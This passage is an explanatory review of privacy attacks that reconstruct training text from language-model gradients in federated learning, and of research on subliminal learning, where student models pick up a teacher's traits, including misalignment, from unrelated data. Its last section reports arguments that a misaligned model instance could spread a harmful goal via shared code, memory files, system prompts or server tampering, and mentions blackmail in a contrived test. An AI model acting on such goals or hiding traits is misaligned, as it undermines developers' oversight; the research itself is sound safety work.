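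Training for many steps before sending an update, as in federated averaging, offers little protection. The token vectors entering the first layer stay the same from step to step, so the summed update is still a product of the same inputs. After ten passes over 16 reviews, DAGER still scored 95.4 on GPT-2.

Adapters make this attack harder. The gradient of an adapter matrix has only as many columns as the adapter's rank, so the test works only if the number of tokens in the batch doesn't exceed the rank. DAGER scored about 95 with a rank of 256, but Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) note in *MineGrad* that ranks are typically between 1 and 64. An adapter of rank 16 would limit DAGER to batches of 16 tokens, about one short sentence.

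### Larger batches, longer texts and noisy gradients

The March 2025 survey *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* noted a lack of research on leaks from adapters. Several attacks have since appeared. *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) reports recovering text from several kinds of adapter, and from larger batches and longer texts than earlier attacks could handle. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), Badiya, Manna and colleagues reconstructed images from adapters for vision models, with the help of extra trainable position vectors that the server told participants to use.

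*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) describes an attack on batches of long texts. The attack ranks tokens by how well they fit the gradient, rather than requiring each one to pass an exact test. It then uses a language model to assemble likely sentences, calculates the gradient each would produce, and looks for a small set whose gradients add up to the observed one. With 16 long film reviews and the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, it scored 76.4, compared with 31.6 for DAGER. These scores are labeled ROUGE-L in the main results, but for smaller batches the same numbers are labeled ROUGE-2, a different measure of overlap, in an appendix. DAGER recovered a single long review almost perfectly, so the difficulty comes from mixing several texts rather than from their length.

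Noise also disrupts an exact test, so *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) searches for the token vectors closest to the gradient's subspace, without requiring a perfect fit. The paper tests this attack on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with 16-token texts, after adding random noise to every number in the gradient.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Score with one text | Score with eight texts |
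|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8 | 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 97.4 | 83.9 |
| 0.0001 | 94.1 | 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 71.1 | 19.4 |

In the same tests, DAGER scored zero whenever noise was added. This comparison probably understates how well DAGER can handle noise. Its developers had already adapted it to noise by combining several layers, and that version scored 74.0 on GPT-2 at the lowest noise level.

### Other participants as attackers

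The attacker could be a participant rather than the server. Every participant receives the shared model before and after each round, and can subtract one version from the other to get the combined update. With ten equally weighted participants and plain averaging, an attacker can multiply the average by ten and subtract their own update to get the sum of the other nine updates.

*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) reports that a participant who otherwise follows the rules can recover other participants' exact sentences in this setting, even when there are more tokens than dimensions. The reported precision is 100%, so the recovered sentences are genuine, but the participant may not recover all of them. The sentences leak from one participant's copy of the model to another's through an honest server. The combined update doesn't by itself show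 who wrote a sentence, though the sentence's content may.

### When the server sends altered weights

All of these attacks on text work even when the server (or participant) is "honest but curious", meaning that it follows the training procedure and only analyses what it receives. A malicious server can also send participants weights designed to make their gradients reveal more.

*Decepticons* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) showed how to recover private text from a transformer's gradients. The attack changes the model's weights but not the participants' software. It begins with the gradient of the table that stores a vector for each token. Even with unaltered weights, this gradient shows which tokens a participant used and roughly how often, but not their order.

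To find the order, the server turns the feed-forward layers into a sorting device. For a single token, the gradient of a weight is the input times the error, and the gradient of the bias (a number the layer adds to its output) is just the error. Dividing one by the other gives the input:

(input × error) / error = input

With many tokens, these gradients are summed together. The attack therefore sets the weights so that different tokens activate different numbers of rows in the layer. If tokens A and B both activate one row and only A activates the next, subtracting the second row's gradients from the first's leaves only B's. The recovered vector also contains the token's position.

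Normal attention would interfere with this by mixing information from many tokens into each vector. The altered attention layer gives every token the same query, which matches only the key of the first position. If the scores for three tokens are 10, 0 and 0, softmax gives the first token a weight above 0.999. The layer then copies part of the first token's vector into a reserved part of every vector in that text and leaves the rest of each vector almost unchanged. The server can use this copy as a label to tell which tokens belong to the same text, even if the update combines texts from many people.

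With GPT-2, the attack put more than 90% of tokens in their exact positions for single texts of over 1,000 tokens. It also recovered almost all the tokens from the combined updates of more than 100 users with 32 tokens each, and placed more than half correctly. Secure aggregation would therefore not have stopped it. The server can send the altered weights once, collect the updates and return to normal weights in the next round.

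The Decepticons attack uses gradients that participants don't send if they train only adapters. MineGrad, by Sami and colleagues, uses the adapter gradients instead. They assume that the server also supplies the frozen model and can tamper with it beforehand. The server gives each position a very distinctive vector, with entries of around 100, whereas those of ordinary word vectors lie between −1 and 1. Each column of an adapter matrix's gradient then mainly reveals the token at one position. An adapter of rank 16 can reveal up to 16 tokens per layer, but different layers can target different positions, so the total across layers may be much higher than 16.

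### How participants can detect tampering

Such weights look unusual, so a participant can check for them before training. Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, list the signs of Decepticons in an attention layer: query weights of zero, key weights that pass their input through unchanged, and value weights that pass through only part of it. Fowl and colleagues doubt that this check is a reliable defence, because an attacker can add a little noise to the weights or find another arrangement that works, and defenders would always be reacting to the last attack.

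Wang and Li propose a check that doesn't look for a particular pattern. The participant first trains the received model for five steps on 128 of their own examples. After each step, the software records the average, spread and largest value of the weights in the layers that attackers usually target, including the first and last attention layers. It then calculates

Z = (current value − earlier average) / earlier standard deviation

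and warns the participant if Z is too large. The idea is that ordinary training changes a genuine model gradually but makes abrupt changes to one designed for something else. If the check raises an alarm, the participant sends no update in that round. The whole check took less than a second.

In the reported test, Z stayed below 4,000 during normal training but reached about 97 billion for some values in a tampered model. That test used an image model without attention layers and a different attack, so the check remains untested against Decepticons and MineGrad. It might well miss changes to a frozen model, since frozen weights don't change during the five steps. A participant could rule out such changes by downloading the model directly from a trusted developer or by comparing its hash with a published one.

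Wang and Li conclude that malicious servers aren't a serious threat in practice, because an attack can't be both very effective and well hidden. They also argue that several steps of local training overwrite subtle tampering. But Fowl and colleagues note that the server often sets the participants' learning rate, and could choose one that makes many steps behave like a single gradient. Inspecting the weights also can't expose an honest but curious server, because it hasn't changed anything.

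### What protection costs

Participants can make inversion harder with little downside by combining more texts in each update or using low-rank adapters. Neither method is reliable, since newer attacks have overcome both in at least some settings.

Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the participants' updates to the server. If 100 participants contribute 100 tokens each, the sum covers 10,000 tokens. DAGER's exact test would fail because this is well above Llama 2 7B's 4,096 dimensions. But the server also can't inspect individual updates to filter out poisoned ones, and secure aggregation doesn't stop the attack by another participant, which works on combined updates.

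Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them, has a similar purpose. It takes a lot of computing, so *SHE-LoRA* (2025) has participants encrypt only the adapter weights it ranks as most important. The server can still read the other weights.

Adding enough noise protects against every kind of attacker. In the GPT-2 tests, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0005 cut *DAGER*'s score to 5.6, while 0.001 reduced the model's accuracy at classifying reviews from over 87% to below 80%. Kalikman and colleagues found that Gemma 3 tolerated more noise, with accuracy hardly falling until the noise exceeded 0.01. But they tested their attack only up to 0.001, so stronger noise might have stopped it without much loss of accuracy.

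None of these experiments used full differential privacy. Its guarantee would also hold against future attacks, whereas noise tuned to defeat DAGER gave much less protection against DAGER's successor. Fowl and colleagues recommend that participants add the noise on their own devices so they don't have to trust the server. The noise makes the shared model noticeably less accurate, and other research they cite found that differential privacy harms accuracy most for underrepresented groups. So a hospital with unusual patients might gain the least from the shared model, even though its records may be the easiest to trace back to a person.

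## Can a trait pass between models through training data alone?

A model can pick up a trait from another model by training on text that the other model wrote, even if the text looks meaningless. This can happen without anyone sending a training update or sharing a server.

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher writes rude text, the student learns to be rude. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student can also acquire a teacher's trait from text unrelated to that trait, an effect they named subliminal learning. *Nature* published their study in April 2026, according to the Nature Asia press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026).

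### Owls in number lists

In *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, Brodsky describes the main experiment. The researchers prompted a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". They discarded replies that contained anything else and trained another copy of the original model on the rest. This copy developed a preference for owls, although its training data never mentioned an animal.

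*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples. Traits also passed through computer code and step-by-step maths solutions. In one case, the teachers had learned to give evasive or wrong answers, and the researchers kept only solutions that looked correct. The students still gave misaligned replies to open-ended questions, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

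The effect depended on which model was trained on the data. Numbers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If the numbers had referred to owls in some general code, Qwen should have been able to learn it too. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers within each reply also destroyed the signal. However, transfer between different models may sometimes be possible. Vo and colleagues cite a study by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which a trait passed between different architectures through ordinary language.

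### Why imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students and teachers that start from the same weights. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the core of the argument. Suppose the teacher's training changes its weights by a small step Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight does. The student now trains to remove this difference. For the squared error, one step of gradient descent with step size η gives

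student's step = η JᵀJ Δ

The matrix JᵀJ is positive semidefinite, which means that multiplying a vector by it never turns the vector by more than a right angle. To see this, multiply the two steps together entry by entry and add up the results:

Δ · (student's step) = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points against the teacher's, whatever the input is about. If the teacher's step increased its preference for owls, a small enough imitation step on number lists can't, to a first approximation, reduce the student's preference for them.

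Suppose a model has two weights, and learning about owls changes the teacher's by (0.1, 0.2). For one number list, the output rises by 3 for each unit of the first weight and falls by 1 for each unit of the second, so J = (3, −1). The teacher's output is therefore higher than the student's by 3 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.1. With a step size of 1, the student's weights change by 0.1 × (3, −1) = (0.3, −0.1). The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the dot product of the two changes is still positive, at 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01.

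Suppose instead that the student started from different weights, for which J is (−3, 1). To raise its output by the same 0.1, it moves by (−0.3, 0.1). The product is −0.01, so imitating the teacher moves the student away from the teacher's step.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) showed the effect in a small image classifier with ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits with the first ten outputs. The student started with the same random weights and learned only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Although it had never trained on images of digits, the student then recognised 55.3% of real digits on average over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

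*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying et al., 2026) uses a similar derivation to explain why noise works better than real images here. Noise exercises more of the network, so the extra outputs reflect more of what the teacher has learned. Having more of these outputs helps for the same reason.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only one small step. After that, the student has new weights and a new J, and nothing guarantees that the next step also points towards the teacher. Kitkana and Arora therefore compared the directions throughout training. In 78% of steps, imitating the extra outputs also improved digit recognition, but only very slightly. The average cosine similarity was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When they removed this small shared component from the steps, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student copied the extra outputs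 as well as before. The whole gain in digit recognition therefore came from small effects in a consistent direction adding up over many steps.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) extends the theory to a full training run. It proves that the trait grows if the total push towards it exceeds the combined effect of everything else, even if some individual steps move away from the trait. However, the result describes a completed run and doesn't predict which traits will transfer.

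The approximation also gets worse as the teacher moves further from the shared starting point. Zhang and Chen found that a student's gains increased as the teacher's weights changed more, then decreased once the change became large.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the student moves at all. If JΔ is zero, the outputs that the student copies don't reflect the teacher's change. Zhang and Chen tested this with networks that recognised both digits and clothes. They taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then had the student copy only the teacher's answers about digits. A convolutional network, a standard type for images, passed on practically none of the confusion. With a small, fully connected network, the student made the mistake about 41% as often as the teacher.

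Language model experiments depart further from the theorem's assumptions. Many of them give the teacher its trait through a system prompt, so the teacher's weights never change and there is no step Δ for the student to follow. They also commonly train the student with Adam, an optimiser that sets a separate step size for each weight from running averages of its gradients and their squares. These separate step sizes can break the guarantee. If Adam made the second weight's step ten times as large in the example, the student would move by (0.3, −1), and the product with the teacher's step would be −0.17.

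### The dispute over causes

Yet in language models, the effect seems to require conditions that the theorem doesn't cover. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Students acquired the teacher's preference when training used a low-rank adapter and an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. They didn't acquire it when training updated all their weights or used plain gradient descent, even though plain gradient descent fitted the number lists about equally well.

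Blank and colleagues attribute the failure of plain gradient descent to pass on the trait to a few adapter weights with very large gradients, which obscure the trait's weak signal. Adam shrinks the steps for those weights. Another study reported subliminal learning with carefully tuned plain gradient descent, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

The researchers explain what the student learns as a steering vector, a set of values that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They compared the teacher's activations with and without the instruction to love an animal and took the average difference as the teacher's vector. Training shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Adding this shift to an untrained copy produced the preference, and undoing it in the student removed more than half of the preference. When the researchers removed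 the teacher's vector while the teacher was writing the numbers used for training, almost nothing transferred.

This would explain why traits fail to transfer between different models, since each model represents the same concept with a different direction. It also helps predict which traits transfer. Among 16 animals, those whose vector could change an untrained model's favourite were mostly the ones students came to prefer.

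Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider the effect much more fragile. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves. Before training, Qwen named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, it did so in 1.0% with a LoRA adapter of rank 2, 50.4% with rank 32 and 10.3% with rank 512. They found no effect when they trained all the weights.

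The system prompt mattered just as much. One set of students trained with a system prompt identifying the model as ChatGPT. At rank 8, these students named wolves 97.9% of the time under that prompt but 0.9% of the time under Qwen's usual one. A developer who tests a student with a different prompt from the one used in training could miss the trait.

Nief and colleagues traced much of the effect to the early feed-forward layers at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt. Attention layers then had to carry the signal to the point where the model writes its answer. But the trait still passed from teacher to student when Vo and colleagues trained adapters for the attention layers alone, so feed-forward layers aren't the only possible carrier.

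*Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (Xu, 2026) examines what happens after training on the trait-bearing data ends. Xu trained one copy of a small Qwen model on numbers from an owl-loving teacher and another on numbers from a neutral one, then continued training both on the same data without the owl signal. Copying only the optimiser's running average of gradients from the first run into the second changed nothing at first, because that average isn't part of the model. But later updates incorporated it into the weights, and the two runs diverged. Copying both the average and the weights reproduced almost the full effect on behaviour.

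The later data also determined that effect. Depending on which of three specially designed continuations followed, the same stored difference changed a score for owl answers by −0.66, +0.01 or +0.66. A training run can therefore retain a trace of the teacher without producing the teacher's trait.

These explanations are partly compatible. A steering vector describes what the student learns, gradient alignment describes why imitation makes the student learn it, and the optimiser can preserve the influence for a while. Researchers disagree mainly about how far the effect extends beyond adapters. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably when they fine-tuned OpenAI's models through the company's service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service changes the weights.

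### Ten generations of students

If a student can become the next teacher, a trait could pass down a chain of models. Vo and colleagues tested this with three chains of ten generations each. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, had it write number lists, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Each new copy then wrote the lists used to train the next, so only the first teacher was trained on text about owls.

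The teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation of students and 21.1% in the tenth. After the first generation, each generation's rate was on average about a tenth lower than the previous one's. The untrained model mentioned no owls in 300 answers.

These rates may not be typical, because the researchers chose two of the three teachers on the basis that they wrote many usable lists. Another teacher answered mostly in words, so the filter left too little data to pass the trait on. Every student also began as a copy of the same original model. Switching to an unrelated model partway through would probably have ended the chain.

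When the researchers removed Qwen's usual system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their activations were still shifted in the teachers' direction on every question. The researchers then took the shift measured in a tenth-generation student with the usual prompt in place and added it to the untrained model, which made that model mention owls even without the prompt. A trait can therefore be present inside a model even when its answers under one prompt don't show it.

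Subliminal learning differs from model collapse, in which models get worse after repeated training on other models' outputs. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that subliminal learning needn't reduce performance, so routine quality tests might not reveal it.

### Finding a trait nobody is looking for

Removing bad examples from the training data, an obvious defence, often works surprisingly poorly, according to Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*. The post discusses traits that Gemini models acquired in fine-tuning, including negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. It considers seven possible reasons filters fail, so these cases don't prove subliminal learning was responsible.

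Testing the student for the teacher's trait can also miss the change. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training changed the probability of 30 possible answers, such as 30 colours. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more probability than the teacher's preferred one. For instance, training on numbers from a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald".

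Knowing that the data came from a harmless source doesn't help much either. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed a model's favourite animal without using a teacher that had a trait. They generated random numbers and left selected ones out of the loss, so that the model didn't learn to predict them. The most effective numbers differed between models and even between training runs of the same model, so nobody could compile a general list of numbers to avoid.

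Most defences assume that the developer knows the trait. One leaves out tokens that the teacher would have chosen differently with another trait, and another removes the steering vector. Liminal training, which keeps the student close to the original model early on, doesn't need this knowledge, but it hardly helped in Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, where accuracy fell only from 55.3% to 49.0%.

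Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, try to find an unknown trait from the weights. The same teacher writes several datasets for different tasks, and a separate copy of the original model trains on each. The skills these copies learn vary with the task, but the trait should change every copy in much the same way. The method therefore divides the average change by how much the changes vary:

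trait direction ∝ S⁻¹ × (average update)

Here S is the covariance matrix, which records how the updates differ from their average.

Suppose three updates contain a trait with strengths 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and a skill with strengths 2, 6 and 10. On average, the skill is six times as strong as the trait, but its variance is about 10.7, compared with 0.0067 for the trait. Dividing each mean by its variance therefore gives the trait a score of about 150 and the skill about 0.56. The developer can then amplify the resulting direction until the model brings up the trait unprompted, identify the trait, and subtract the direction from the weights.

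Egan and colleagues report that this method recovered animal preferences without any hint of what to look for, and that removing them hardly affected the model's performance on its tasks. However, the method always returns some direction, whether or not a trait exists. It can also fail if the tasks need the trait or if the trait varies between datasets. Harmful behaviour may be harder to isolate than an animal preference.

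### From deployed models back into training

Vo and colleagues mention several ways the outputs of deployed models can enter later training: large synthetic datasets, models that learn from their own outputs, and web pages that contain generated text. Someone may also fine-tune an openly available base model on replies from its own instruction-trained version. This case is closest to the experiments because the two models share a starting point.

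A model trained from new random weights should be much safer from subliminal learning, though it can still imitate bad behaviour visible in the text. Cloud told Brodsky that developers need to worry about the effect in only "a limited number of settings".

Continual updating would be one of those settings. Suppose a company retrained a model every night on that day's conversations. An instance that had picked up a trait from its context would resemble the prompted teachers in the experiments, because it would have the same weights as the future student but behave differently. By the next morning, every instance could have a weak version of the trait. Today, months may pass between a conversation and any model trained on it, which gives the developer time to test the new model before release.

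The experiments probably overstate how strongly one instance could affect the others this way. All of a student's training data came from a teacher with the trait, whereas one instance would write a tiny share of a day's conversations. A trait would be more likely to spread if many instances picked it up from the same source. If the company restored the previous day's weights to remove the trait, Xu's results suggest that it should also restore the optimiser's running averages, since they can carry part of the influence into later updates.

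Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that misalignment could spread between instances of a deployed model. A model might behave well in almost every test but occasionally adopt a harmful goal when working on an ambitious real task. An instance with a long-term goal has a reason to pass it on, because more instances would then work towards it. It could spread the goal through shared code, memory files or system prompts, or by tampering with the servers that run the model.

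Redwood Research considers this the most plausible near-term way for a model to become consistently hostile to its developers, though still quite unlikely with the models that were current when its post appeared. The post gives a partial precedent from xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, a behaviour that spread through public posts.

Online training updates are a small part of the post's argument, and it describes them as speculative. According to the post, instances might also pass on traits subliminally through text in their context, without any training, but seriously harmful behaviour would probably still be noticeable. Only training updates would change the weights, so developers could stop a trait spreading by any other route without retraining the model.

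Google's Gboard keyboard already learns across users through federated learning. It is unclear how far companies do the same with large language models in continual use.
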